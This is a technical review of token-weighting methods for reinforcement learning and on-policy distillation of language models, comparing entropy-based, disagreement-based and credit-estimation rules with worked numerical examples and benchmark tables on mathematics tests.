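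Agreement among a teacher's samples does not reveal an error that the teacher makes repeatedly. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and the trainer accepts a question when at least three of four sampled answers agree. If the wrong answers are all different, the agreed answer is always correct. If the teacher makes the same mistake in the other 40% of samples, the agreed answer is wrong for 27% of the accepted questions.

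### Signals the student can learn from

A student may not improve even when its teacher's signal is reliable. Distilling the 7-billion-parameter teacher, which had an AUROC of 0.75, into the 1.5-billion-parameter student brought no improvement. Distilling a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning, which had an AUROC of 0.73, closed more than 80% of the gap between the student and that teacher.

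Under reverse KL, the expected gradient on a token's logit scales with the student's probability for that token, so a large disagreement with the teacher can produce a small update. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the student gives one of them a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the KL is 0.69 nats, but the expected gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.007. If the student gives it 0.3 and the teacher 0.6, the KL is just 0.18 nats, but the gradient is 0.26, nearly 40 times as large. Li and colleagues found that training only on tokens that both models ranked among their 16 most likely worked about as well as training on all of the student's top 16.

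*Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a signal's teachability as its local compatibility with the student. In the paper's tests, teachability was a better predictor than KL alone of how much the student would improve at a fixed prefix. Applying the distillation loss only to the 5% of positions with the highest teachability often gave better results than applying it to every token, and required no reward model or answer checker.

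### Changing the rollouts instead of the weights

A token weight can only reduce the damage after the student has written a prefix where the teacher is of little use. The alternative is to produce fewer such prefixes. *MiniLLM* did this in 2023 by using the teacher as well as the student to sample text, which reduced repeated phrases.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, derive a mixture for this purpose. They look for the sampling distribution with the highest expected log-probability gap that stays within a fixed KL of the student. The solution is

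$$q(v \mid c) \propto \pi_\theta(v \mid c)^{1-\eta}\,\pi_T(v \mid c)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ sets the teacher's share. If the student gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the mixture with $\eta = 0.5$ gives 0.6 and 0.4. Running both models at every step would be slow, so Chen and colleagues train a third model to imitate the mixture and write the rollouts.

Token weights are used again here, this time to correct for the changed sampling. Each term is weighted by the ratio of the student's probability to the sampler's for the preceding token, clipped to a fixed range. An exact correction for the whole prefix would restore the expected update of ordinary on-policy distillation. The one-token ratio corrects only partly, so training still shifts towards prefixes that the teacher is more likely to reach.

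The shift counteracts a problem that grew during standard distillation. Chen and colleagues had the teacher complete both the student's partial answers and its own, then scored the results with a model that grades reasoning steps. By the end of standard training, the teacher's completion of the student's text scored more than 0.1 lower than its completion of its own text on about 24% of prompts. With the mixture, that share stayed near zero.

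Across eight mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 16.05 with standard distillation to 17.51 with the mixture for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and from 28.46 to 35.37 for a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are larger than those from position weights, but much of the improvement may come simply from students finishing more of their answers. After standard distillation, the larger student's answers averaged 16,330 tokens, and no average in the comparison exceeded 16,380, so most of those answers probably hit a length limit. With the mixture, its answers averaged 9,630 tokens.

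## Giving uncertain tokens more credit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with an answer checker needs no teacher, so the only entropy available to the trainer is the student's own. Several methods give tokens more weight where that entropy is high, whereas EGRSD gives them less where the teacher's entropy is high. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Where the student is nearly certain of the next token, that choice explains little of why some rollouts succeed and others fail.
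2. Where the student is uncertain, the choice often decides whether the answer will be correct.
3. A token that decides the outcome deserves more of the credit or blame for it.

The first premise is nearly a theorem. Suppose an answer is correct if the student picks one of two tokens and wrong if it picks the other. If the student gives each token a probability of 0.5, the reward variance is 0.25. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the variance is 0.0099. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a general bound of this kind, showing that when entropy is low, the average link between the choice of token and the reward cannot be strong.

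However, high entropy does not guarantee such a link, so the second premise needs evidence. A student may be as uncertain between "so" and "thus" as between "induction" and "cases". The bound also doesn't show that confident tokens are harmless. A student can assign 99% probability to a fatal mistake, and its rollouts then rarely show what would have followed a different token.

Giving more weight to tokens where the student is unsure is compatible with reducing weights where a teacher is unsure. In distillation the teacher supplies the training signal, so its uncertainty might mean a poor signal. In reinforcement learning the signal comes from the checker, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the student's uncertainty. At a prefix where the student gives two tokens 0.5 each and a teacher gives one of them 0.99, both rules give a high weight. They are more likely to conflict in self-distillation,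 where the teacher is the same model with a solution added and is probably unsure in many of the same places. Even within reinforcement learning, however, the variance bound in *ResT* favours lower weights for uncertain tokens, because they tend to have larger gradients.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

This line of work began with *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while word endings and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest. The paper calls all high-entropy tokens forks, so it uses the word more broadly than Ke and colleagues do.

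The researchers first varied how randomly the model samples. Reducing randomness at forks lowered AIME accuracy much more than reducing it elsewhere. They then trained models with the *DAPO* recipe but kept the gradient only for the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy, which gives those tokens a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 70.7 on six mathematics tests (avg@16) when trained on the top 20% of tokens, compared with 66.6 when trained on all tokens. The same change raised the average from 61.4 to 64.4 for the 14-billion-parameter model, but only from 53.7 to 54.2 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The largest gain on a single test was 11 points, or about three problems, for the largest model on AIME 2025. The rule also beat uniform weighting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but both versions scored so low on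 AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

They attribute the gains to exploration. The student's average entropy stayed higher when it trained on the top 20% of tokens than on the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them. Answers also became longer, by about 1,400 to 2,900 tokens on average, so the students may have improved because they reasoned for longer. The rule adds almost no computation, because the trainer already has the logits needed to calculate entropy. It also saves little computation, because the student still has to generate the whole answer.

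The paper concludes that low-entropy tokens contribute little to reasoning, and reports that training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy worked much worse than training on all tokens. But half of all tokens already had almost no influence on training. The bound in the section on variance implies that a prefix with an entropy of 0.01 nats has an expected squared logit gradient of at most 0.01. Setting the weight of such tokens to zero therefore changes training much less than one would expect from the number of tokens discarded.

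### Entropy as a stand-in for gradient size

Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) explain this observation in *GMTS*. They prove that when the sampled token has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the ratio of the logarithm of its gradient norm at the logits to the logarithm of the entropy approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The two quantities therefore shrink together, so selecting high-entropy tokens roughly means selecting those with large gradients. The proof covers only likely tokens. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and samples the second, the gradient norm is 1.4 although the entropy is only 0.06 nats.

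If gradient size is what matters, entropy leaves out the advantage. GMTS (Gradient Magnitude-based Token Selection) therefore ranks tokens by

$$\delta_t = |H_t\,\omega_t|,$$

where $H_t$ is the student's entropy and $\omega_t$ is the factor that multiplies the token's log-probability gradient. This factor is close to the advantage unless clipping sets it to zero. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, a token with an entropy of 0.5 nats scores 0.87 in a correct answer, while one with 1.4 nats scores 0.81 in a wrong answer. GMTS thus favours the rarer outcome as well as uncertain tokens.

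Across four pairings of model size and training recipe in mathematics, training on the top 20% of tokens by this score raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points over training on all tokens, and by 1.3 to 3.4 points over selecting tokens by entropy. Each result comes from one training seed. The score uses quantities already available during training, so it adds minimal overhead.

Another experiment in the same paper weakens the claim that confident tokens hardly matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 before training and 41.1 after training on all tokens. Training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy raised the score to 35.8, about four fifths of the full improvement. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, but confident tokens clearly carry a usable signal.

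Later tests also help in judging the original result. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics from Lv and colleagues and from *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used the top-20% rule as a baseline for its own method.

| Study | Starting model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, *DAPO* | 41.1 | 40.0 |
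| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *DAPO* | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The average gain over these eight comparisons is 0.03 points. All the models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the original study also found a weak effect at that size.

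There is less evidence for larger models. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, ran the rule on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The model gained 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 1.5 on AIME 2025 and 0.8 on MATH-500. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained 9.6 points on AIME 2024, so the benefit did not grow with size there. The rule may need long answers to work well, or the original 32-billion-parameter result may have been due to chance.

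Applying one entropy cutoff to the whole batch also tilts the update from reinforcing correct answers towards penalising failed ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared correct and failed answers to the same questions and found higher token entropy in the failed ones under all six training objectives tested. The top 20% of a batch therefore includes a larger share of the tokens in failed answers than of those in correct ones.

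### Sharing out a reward by entropy

Tan and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing selection with a graded reward. Their method is called Group Token Policy Optimization (GTPO). In a correct answer $i$, the token at position $t$ receives

$$\tilde r_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\, d_t\, \frac{H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}},$$

where the sum runs over the correct answers in the group and $d_t$ is the number of them that are at least $t$ tokens long. The method thus compares a token with the tokens at the same position in other correct answers, not with its neighbours in its own answer. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$.

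Take two correct answers, A and B, of five tokens each:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in A | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Entropy in B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| A's share | 25% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| Reward in A | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Reward in B | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

The rewards at each position add up to 2.2, so entropy only changes how that total is divided. But the highest reward goes to B's last token, even though its entropy is only 0.08 nats, because A's last token is more certain still. A's second token, the most uncertain of all, gets slightly less. The fifth tokens of two answers are usually unrelated, so comparing them adds noise. Tan and colleagues leave open whether comparing tokens within an answer would work better.

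In wrong answers, the method uses $1/H$ instead of $H$ and makes the reward negative, so the most confident tokens get the largest penalties. For example, if one of 12 wrong answers in a group has far lower entropy than the others at some position, its token there gets a reward of almost −2.2, while the others get about −1. Many tokens have nearly zero entropy, and tiny differences in entropy between them can change their penalties a lot.

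The final step standardises the rewards. If the mean and standard deviation covered only the correct answers, the constant $\alpha_1$ would cancel, and A's first and last tokens would get advantages of −1.06 and −1.27 despite being part of a correct answer. The formulas define a reward of zero for tokens in wrong answers, which makes more sense if the average includes them. With ten such tokens in the example, the advantages of the correct tokens range from 0.89 to 1.11, which makes GTPO a mild correction.

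The reported gains are larger than one would expect from it. The paper's second method, GRPO-S, uses each answer's average entropy to set a single reward for all its tokens.

| Model and test (mean accuracy) | GRPO | *DAPO* | GTPO | GRPO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 28.4 | 21.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
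| 32B, AIME 2025 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 25.1 |

GRPO-S does about as well as GTPO even though it treats all tokens in an answer alike, so the gains probably don't come from finding the decisive tokens. They may come from favouring uncertain correct answers as a whole, or from the penalty on overlong answers that Tan and colleagues also added. Both methods need only the entropies. Doubling the entropy bonus to 0.2 made GRPO-S worse.

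### Opposite rules for success and failure

Yeo and colleagues tested directly whether uncertain and confident tokens should count differently in correct and wrong answers. They took 20 moderately difficult problems for each of two Qwen3 base models and picked two correct and two wrong answers per problem. In each answer they chose 32-token stretches with high and with low entropy, at similar relative positions. They then cut the answer off at the start of each stretch and let the model continue from there 64 times.

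| Model | Original answer | Success from low-entropy stretch | Success from high-entropy stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | correct | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | correct | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

When an answer succeeds despite an uncertain stretch, the success is harder to repeat and may need more reinforcement. Failures that include a confident stretch tend to recur. The confident tokens did not necessarily cause the failure, since the student may have made the mistake earlier and then continued from it. However, Yeo and colleagues found that these failing answers could still recover if the student departed from its confident continuation.

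Their method, Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO), multiplies the advantage by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\operatorname{sign}(A)\,h_t}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{u} e^{\kappa\,\operatorname{sign}(A)\,h_u}}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the student's entropy, rescaled so that the batch's 10th percentile becomes 0 and its 90th becomes 1, with values outside that range clipped. With the default $\kappa = \log 4$, the largest weight in an answer is at most four times the smallest. Suppose a fifth of the tokens have $h = 1$ and the rest have $h = 0$. In a correct answer, the uncertain tokens get a weight of 2.5 and the confident ones 0.63. In a wrong answer, the weights are 0.29 and 1.18, respectively.

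EAPO beat GRPO on all four starting models. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests (avg@32) rose from 24.5 to 31.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 26.8 to 34.0 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The gains were smaller for two models that already had reasoning training, from 70.4 to 72.4 and from 73.3 to 74.3. On eight kinds of logic and puzzle tasks not used in training, the base models scored 5.1 and 4.7 points higher than with GRPO. The smaller base model also tried a wider range of answers on difficult problems, where two of its answers gave the same result 10% of the time, compared with 17% under GRPO.

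The most informative experiment varies the rule separately for correct and wrong answers. The scores are for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| More weight in correct answers to | Wrong answers: confident tokens | Wrong answers: equal weights | Wrong answers: uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 31.0 (EAPO) | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| No tokens (equal weights) | 26.1 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| Confident tokens | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 |

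Every step towards EAPO's rule raises the score, in every row and column. Random variation between runs is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

It is harder to say why the rule works. Take a problem that the student solves half the time, so advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, and treat the weights at a prefix as fixed numbers $w_+$ for correct answers and $w_-$ for wrong ones. If the student succeeds with probability $P$ after a given next token, that token's average signal is

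$$w_+ P - w_-(1-P) = (w_+ + w_-)\,P - w_-.$$

The last term is the same for every next token, so it drops out like a baseline. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by $(w_+ + w_-)/2$. In the example above, this factor is 1.40 at uncertain prefixes and 0.90 at confident ones, so on average EAPO gives uncertain choices only slightly more weight.

The opposite rule, in the bottom right corner of the table, swaps $w_+$ and $w_-$. Its average update on such a problem is identical to EAPO's, yet it scored 22.6. On problems that the student rarely solves, correct answers have larger advantages, and EAPO does favour uncertain tokens more. But the rule that favours uncertain tokens in both correct and incorrect answers does so even more strongly, and it scored only 25.4. Most of EAPO's gain must therefore come from something this average leaves out, such as noise in individual batches,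 clipping, or the way each answer's weights depend on its later tokens.

EAPO requires no extra model passes. Larger values of $\kappa$ made learning faster but less stable, so Yeo and colleagues chose $\log 4$. Late in training, the student's entropy was higher than under GRPO but lower than under two other methods that encourage uncertain choices, so the gain does not require high average entropy.

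### Decisions and wording choices

The main objection to all these rules is that a student is also uncertain about wording. Li and colleagues point out in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* that entropy can be high for stylistic choices that barely affect correctness. According to *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), other researchers have warned that most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens. The viability test described earlier is consistent with this, since nearly all the uncertain positions it labelled were harmless.

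Some evidence supports a link between entropy and the outcome. In *ERPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2027) took 50 problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had solved, replaced one token of an answer with a random word or symbol and let the model continue. Accuracy fell further when the replaced token was among the 5% with the highest entropy than when it was among the lowest 5%. But a random token is not one that the model was likely to generate, and inside a formula it may look like an obvious error that the model can correct. Yu and colleagues also caution that a high-entropy token need not be a real branch point.

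Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR) tries to measure the effect of each token. Its more exact version, OAR-P, replaces one token of the answer with a blank, keeps the rest of the text and compares the model's predictions for the final answer. If $P_0$ is the original prediction and $P_t$ the prediction without token $t$, the token's importance is

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_t).$$

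After rescaling, the method reduces the weights of tokens below an importance threshold, raises those above it to as much as three times the threshold weight, and normalises all weights so that they average 1. OAR-G, a version that needs less compute, adds small random noise to all tokens' internal representations at once, then uses one backward pass to estimate how sensitive the final answer is to each token.

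To test these scores, the researchers replaced tokens in 500 answers with the model's second choice and let the model finish the answer from there. They counted a token as decisive if replacing it changed whether the answer was correct. At every cutoff, both versions of OAR found a larger share of the decisive tokens than entropy did. *CreditFilter* (2026) compares five token rules, including OAR-P, the top-20% rule, GTPO and ERPO. In that comparison, only OAR-P measures whether a token is a fork.

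The advantage in accuracy is smaller. The table shows averages over mathematics tests.

| Starting model | GRPO | Entropy bonus | OAR-G | OAR-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

Weighting tokens by entropy yields between a quarter and three fifths of OAR-P's gain and adds almost no computing time. OAR-P multiplies the training time per token by 4.2, or by 18.7 if the trainer tests the tokens one after another. OAR-G takes 1.4 times as much computing time as GRPO and scores within half a point of OAR-P.

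OAR-P may also miss the decisions that matter most. Suppose a student writes "induction" and then a complete proof by induction. Blanking out the word hardly changes the predicted answer, because the rest of the proof is still there. The score measures how much the final answer depends on reading the token, not how the answer would have changed if the student had chosen differently.

OAR is also sensitive to its settings. On MATH-500, GRPO scored 75.8, while a version of OAR-G that only raised weights scored 61.3 and one that only reduced them scored 70.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the score was 74.2, also below GRPO. Only the lowest positive threshold tested in that comparison, 0.3, beat GRPO, with a score of 78.1.

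### Estimating the chance of success

*OPPO* starts from how much a token changes the student's chance of success, which entropy is supposed to stand in for. If $V_t$ is the probability of success before token $t$, the ideal advantage is $V_{t+1} - V_t$. *OPPO* estimates $V_t$ from the model's own probabilities, without a second network.

The method scores each sampled token twice, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without it. The ratio $\lambda_t$ between these two probabilities serves as evidence about whether the rollout is heading for success, and it multiplies the odds:

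$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \lambda_t\,\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}, \qquad V_{t+1} - V_t \approx V_t(1-V_t)\log\lambda_t.$$

The starting value comes from the share of correct answers in the group. If $V_t = 0.5$ and the correct answer makes a token twice as likely, the estimate rises to 0.67. If $V_t$ is already 0.95, the same evidence raises it only to 0.97, so the token gets about a seventh as much credit. The factor $V_t(1-V_t)$ gives more credit to tokens at positions where the outcome is uncertain, regardless of how sure the student is of the next word.

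The estimate is approximate even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in successful rollouts divided by its probability in failed ones, but *OPPO* divides by the token's overall probability instead. Suppose $V_t = 0.5$ and the token has a probability of 0.8 in successful rollouts and 0.4 in failed ones. The correct estimate is 0.67, but *OPPO* gives 0.57. The paper acknowledges that the error is largest near $V_t = 0.5$, where the method assigns the most credit.

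The last step keeps only the size of the estimated change and takes its sign from the outcome of the whole rollout. Without this step, training rewards collapsed after about 150 steps, and AIME 2024 accuracy was 43.0, compared with 49.5 for the full method and 46.4 for GRPO. But the step discards the estimate of whether a token helped or hurt. If a token lowers the estimated chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5 and the student still succeeds, the token gets as much credit as one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.7.

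With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method gained 3.1 points over GRPO on AIME 2024, 3.2 on MATH-500 and 4.5 on AMC 2023, another competition test. Removing the factor $V_t(1-V_t)$ lowered the AIME 2024 score by 2.7 points, slightly less than one problem is worth. On MATH-500, the gain was 0.7 points for answers of up to 256 tokens and 10.8 points for answers of more than 1,024 tokens, as expected if confining credit to undecided positions matters more in long answers.

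*OPPO* needs one extra forward pass per rollout. Scoring the tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model raised AIME 2024 accuracy by a further 1.8 points, but that model has to be run during training. The method also depends on the ratio $\lambda_t$ being informative. *OPPO* reports that its estimates of $V_t$ partway through an answer closely match actual success rates, but a score of the same type did no better than chance in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

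### Reducing extreme updates

Rules that strengthen uncertain tokens can make entropy rise or fall too fast. The section on expected updates traced falling entropy to a correlation between advantages and token probabilities, and a known approximation makes this link explicit:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t),\, A\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Extreme Tokens*, found that a small number of tokens dominate this covariance. They compute each token's contribution $c_t$, the product of its log probability and its advantage after subtracting the mean from each, and use the weight

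$$w_t = e^{-c_t^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the contributions. They then rescale the weights to average 1.

Suppose the mean log probability is −0.3, the mean advantage is 0 and $\sigma = 1$. A token with a probability of 0.99 and an advantage of 1 has $c_t = 0.29$ and, before rescaling, a weight of 0.96. A token with a probability of 0.01 and the same advantage has $c_t = -4.3$ and a weight of about 0.0001. The rule therefore almost removes very unlikely tokens, a more drastic reduction than in the methods that damp their influence. It does so whether a rare choice led to success or failure, although EAPO would often strengthen a rare choice that led to success.

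*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that favouring uncertain prefixes is compatible with limiting unlikely tokens, and compares a token's surprisal with the entropy of its prefix. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3 nats, which is ordinary where the entropy is also 3 nats but extreme where it is 0.2 nats. *ReCo* (2026) reduces the influence of both very unlikely and very likely tokens by weighting each token by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.01 or 0.99.

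On five mathematics tests, the covariance weights raised average accuracy from 52.6 with GRPO to 55.3 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 44.1 to 46.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov, an earlier method that limits only a small fraction of high-covariance tokens, scored 53.6 and 44.7 on the two models. More than half of each gain over GRPO comes from AMC 2023, where the smaller model solved four more of the 40 problems and the larger model solved three more. On AIME 2024, the smaller model solved one problem fewer than with GRPO.

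The evidence on stability is stronger because it comes from larger tests. Under GRPO, the smaller model's entropy first fell and then surged, and its MATH-500 score dropped from 85.0 at step 100 to 79.8 at step 200. With covariance weights, the MATH-500 score fell from 87.0 to 86.4, and the score on a second test with 675 problems rose from 52.0 to 53.5. Calculating the weights requires only averages over the batch, so it adds almost no computation.

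## Weighting by disagreement in distillation

A student's entropy shows where the student is uncertain, but not whether its confident predictions are right. In distillation, the trainer can also compare the student's next-token distribution with the teacher's, and several methods do this to give more weight to tokens where the student still has something to learn.

### Uncertainty crossed with disagreement

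Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, sort tokens by the student's entropy and by the reverse KL between student and teacher. This gives four combinations:

| | The models disagree | The models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Student uncertain | a large correction to an unsettled choice | both models spread their probability in much the same way |
| Student confident | the student is overconfident (3–15% of tokens) | nothing left to learn (40–47% of tokens) |

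The two uncertain groups together make up 40–52% of tokens. In one example where student and teacher disagreed, the student gave 54% probability to "off", which only restated the problem, while the teacher gave 76% to "written" or "increased", either of which would have moved the solution forward. The loss is already near its minimum when an uncertain student agrees with the teacher, for example when both split their probability between "so" and "thus".

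An entropy rule misses tokens on which the student is overconfident. In another example, the student gave 99.8% probability to repeating the variable $k$ from the problem, while the teacher gave 50% to the number 2. The student's entropy at this token was 0.02 nats, about the same as in the middle of a familiar word. Any score that rises with entropy from zero therefore ranks this token with those the student has already mastered.

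TIP's Soft-OR score is high if either quantity is high:

$$s_t = \hat h_t + \hat\delta_t - \hat h_t\hat\delta_t,$$

where $\hat h_t$ is the student's entropy and $\hat\delta_t$ the KL, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An overconfident token with $\hat h_t = 0.02$ and $\hat\delta_t = 0.6$ scores 0.61, and an uncertain one with $\hat h_t = 0.5$ and $\hat\delta_t = 0.1$ scores 0.55. The method keeps the tokens with the highest scores and drops the rest from the loss. Since the rescaling uses the extremes of the batch, one token with a huge KL can push every other $\hat\delta_t$ towards zero, which turns Soft-OR back into selection by entropy.

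The paper also derives an ideal weight, $\phi_t/(\eta\beta M_t)$. Here $\phi_t$ measures how well the token's average gradient agrees with the full gradient, $M_t$ is its mean squared size, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are constants. Xu and colleagues conclude that tokens where a confident student agrees with the teacher should get almost no weight. The formula does not imply this, because halving a token's gradient halves $\phi_t$ and quarters $M_t$, which doubles the ideal weight. Soft-OR therefore has to be justified by experiments.

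Strong disagreement does not guarantee a good correction either. In a third example, the student computed $16+72+72+36+4$ as 190, giving the final 0 a probability of 91%. The teacher's most likely final digit was 6, but the sum is 200, so no digit after "19" could make the answer right.

### Half the tokens, or a tenth

The experiments used three pairs of models and a reverse KL loss over the full vocabulary. The table gives the mean score across MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (avg@16). For the last column, the researchers selected tokens with low student entropy and high forward KL.

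| Teacher and student | All tokens | Top 50% by entropy | Top 50% by Soft-OR | Top 20% by Soft-OR | 10%, overconfident only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 38.2 |
| Llama, 70B to 8B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B | 19.9 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 19.4 |

Training on half the tokens worked at least about as well as training on all of them, and Soft-OR beat entropy for every pair. On MATH-500, where 500 problems make the scores more precise, training on the tokens selected by Soft-OR scored 1.1 to 3.7 points higher than training on all tokens. Training on only the tenth of tokens where the student was most overconfident came within 1.1 points of training on all of them. The comparison leaves out the students' starting scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the total improvement those tokens account for. But the student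 clearly learned less from low-scoring tokens. The Qwen3 student reached 15.5 on AIME 2024 when trained on the half with the lowest Soft-OR scores, compared with 25.7 for the top half.

Overconfident tokens mattered more in a travel-planning task, where one wrong booking can spoil a whole plan. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 12.6 when trained on only the 20% most overconfident tokens and 11.7 when trained on all tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the scores were 13.6 and 12.8.

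Xu and colleagues found no use for the teacher's entropy. It averaged 0.031 for the Qwen3 teacher and 0.067 for the Llama teacher, and they conclude that it is too close to constant to distinguish between tokens. But they define the student's entropy as a fraction of its maximum. If the teacher's figures are fractions too, they correspond to about 0.4 and 0.8 nats, which are large enough for entropy to vary considerably between tokens. The one rule they tested gave more weight to tokens with high teacher entropy, so the result is weak evidence about rules such as EGRSD, which give those tokens less weight.

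### The largest improvement from a small change

Soft-OR combines two plausible signs that a token is worth learning from. *Token Utility for On-Policy Distillation via Local Trust-Region Optimization* (Sadagopan, Chen and Lingam, 2026) instead derives a score from how far the loss at a prefix can fall if the student's next-token distribution may change only by a small fixed amount.

Write $p$ for the student's distribution and $q$ for the teacher's, and let $r(v) = \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. The loss is the reverse KL, which is the average of $r$ under $p$. Now add a small amount $\delta(v)$ to each logit, giving a new distribution $p_\delta$. To leading order, the size of the change and its effect on the loss are

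$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\delta) \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_p(\delta), \qquad \Delta L \approx \operatorname{Cov}_p(r, \delta).$$

If the change may not exceed $\varepsilon$, then $\operatorname{Var}_p(\delta)$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so the loss can fall by at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon\, s}, \qquad s = \operatorname{Var}_{v\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right].$$

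The best change makes $\delta$ proportional to $-r$, which moves the logits straight towards the teacher's. Sadagopan and colleagues reach the same result using the Fisher information matrix, which is why the method is called Fisher Utility Weighting. Each token's weight is proportional to $\sqrt s$, rescaled so that the weights in a batch average 1.

Here are three prefixes with a vocabulary of three tokens:

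| Student | Teacher | KL | $s$ | $\sqrt s$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.49 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The value of $s$ in the first row comes from the three log ratios, 1.25, −1.25 and 0. Their average under the student is $0.7 \times 1.25 - 0.2 \times 1.25 = 0.63$ and the average of their squares is 1.41, so their variance is $1.41 - 0.63^2 = 1.02$. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss can fall by 0.045 at the first prefix, 0.031 at the second and 0.009 at the third.

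The overconfident student in the second row has more than twice the KL of the first but less than half the variance. Here too, a large KL comes with a small update, because the student assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the teacher's most probable token.

A high variance here means that training has more to correct, whereas high variance in a signal is usually a drawback. The log ratios differ from token to token because the student gives some tokens more probability than the teacher does and others less, and training can correct those differences. If the log ratio were the same for every token, the two distributions would be identical. The quantity $s$ is also the variance of the sampled-token loss discussed earlier, where it describes noise. Sadagopan and colleagues avoid nearly all of that noise by averaging the loss over about 19 candidate tokens per position. In both uses, $s$ leaves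 open whether the teacher is right.

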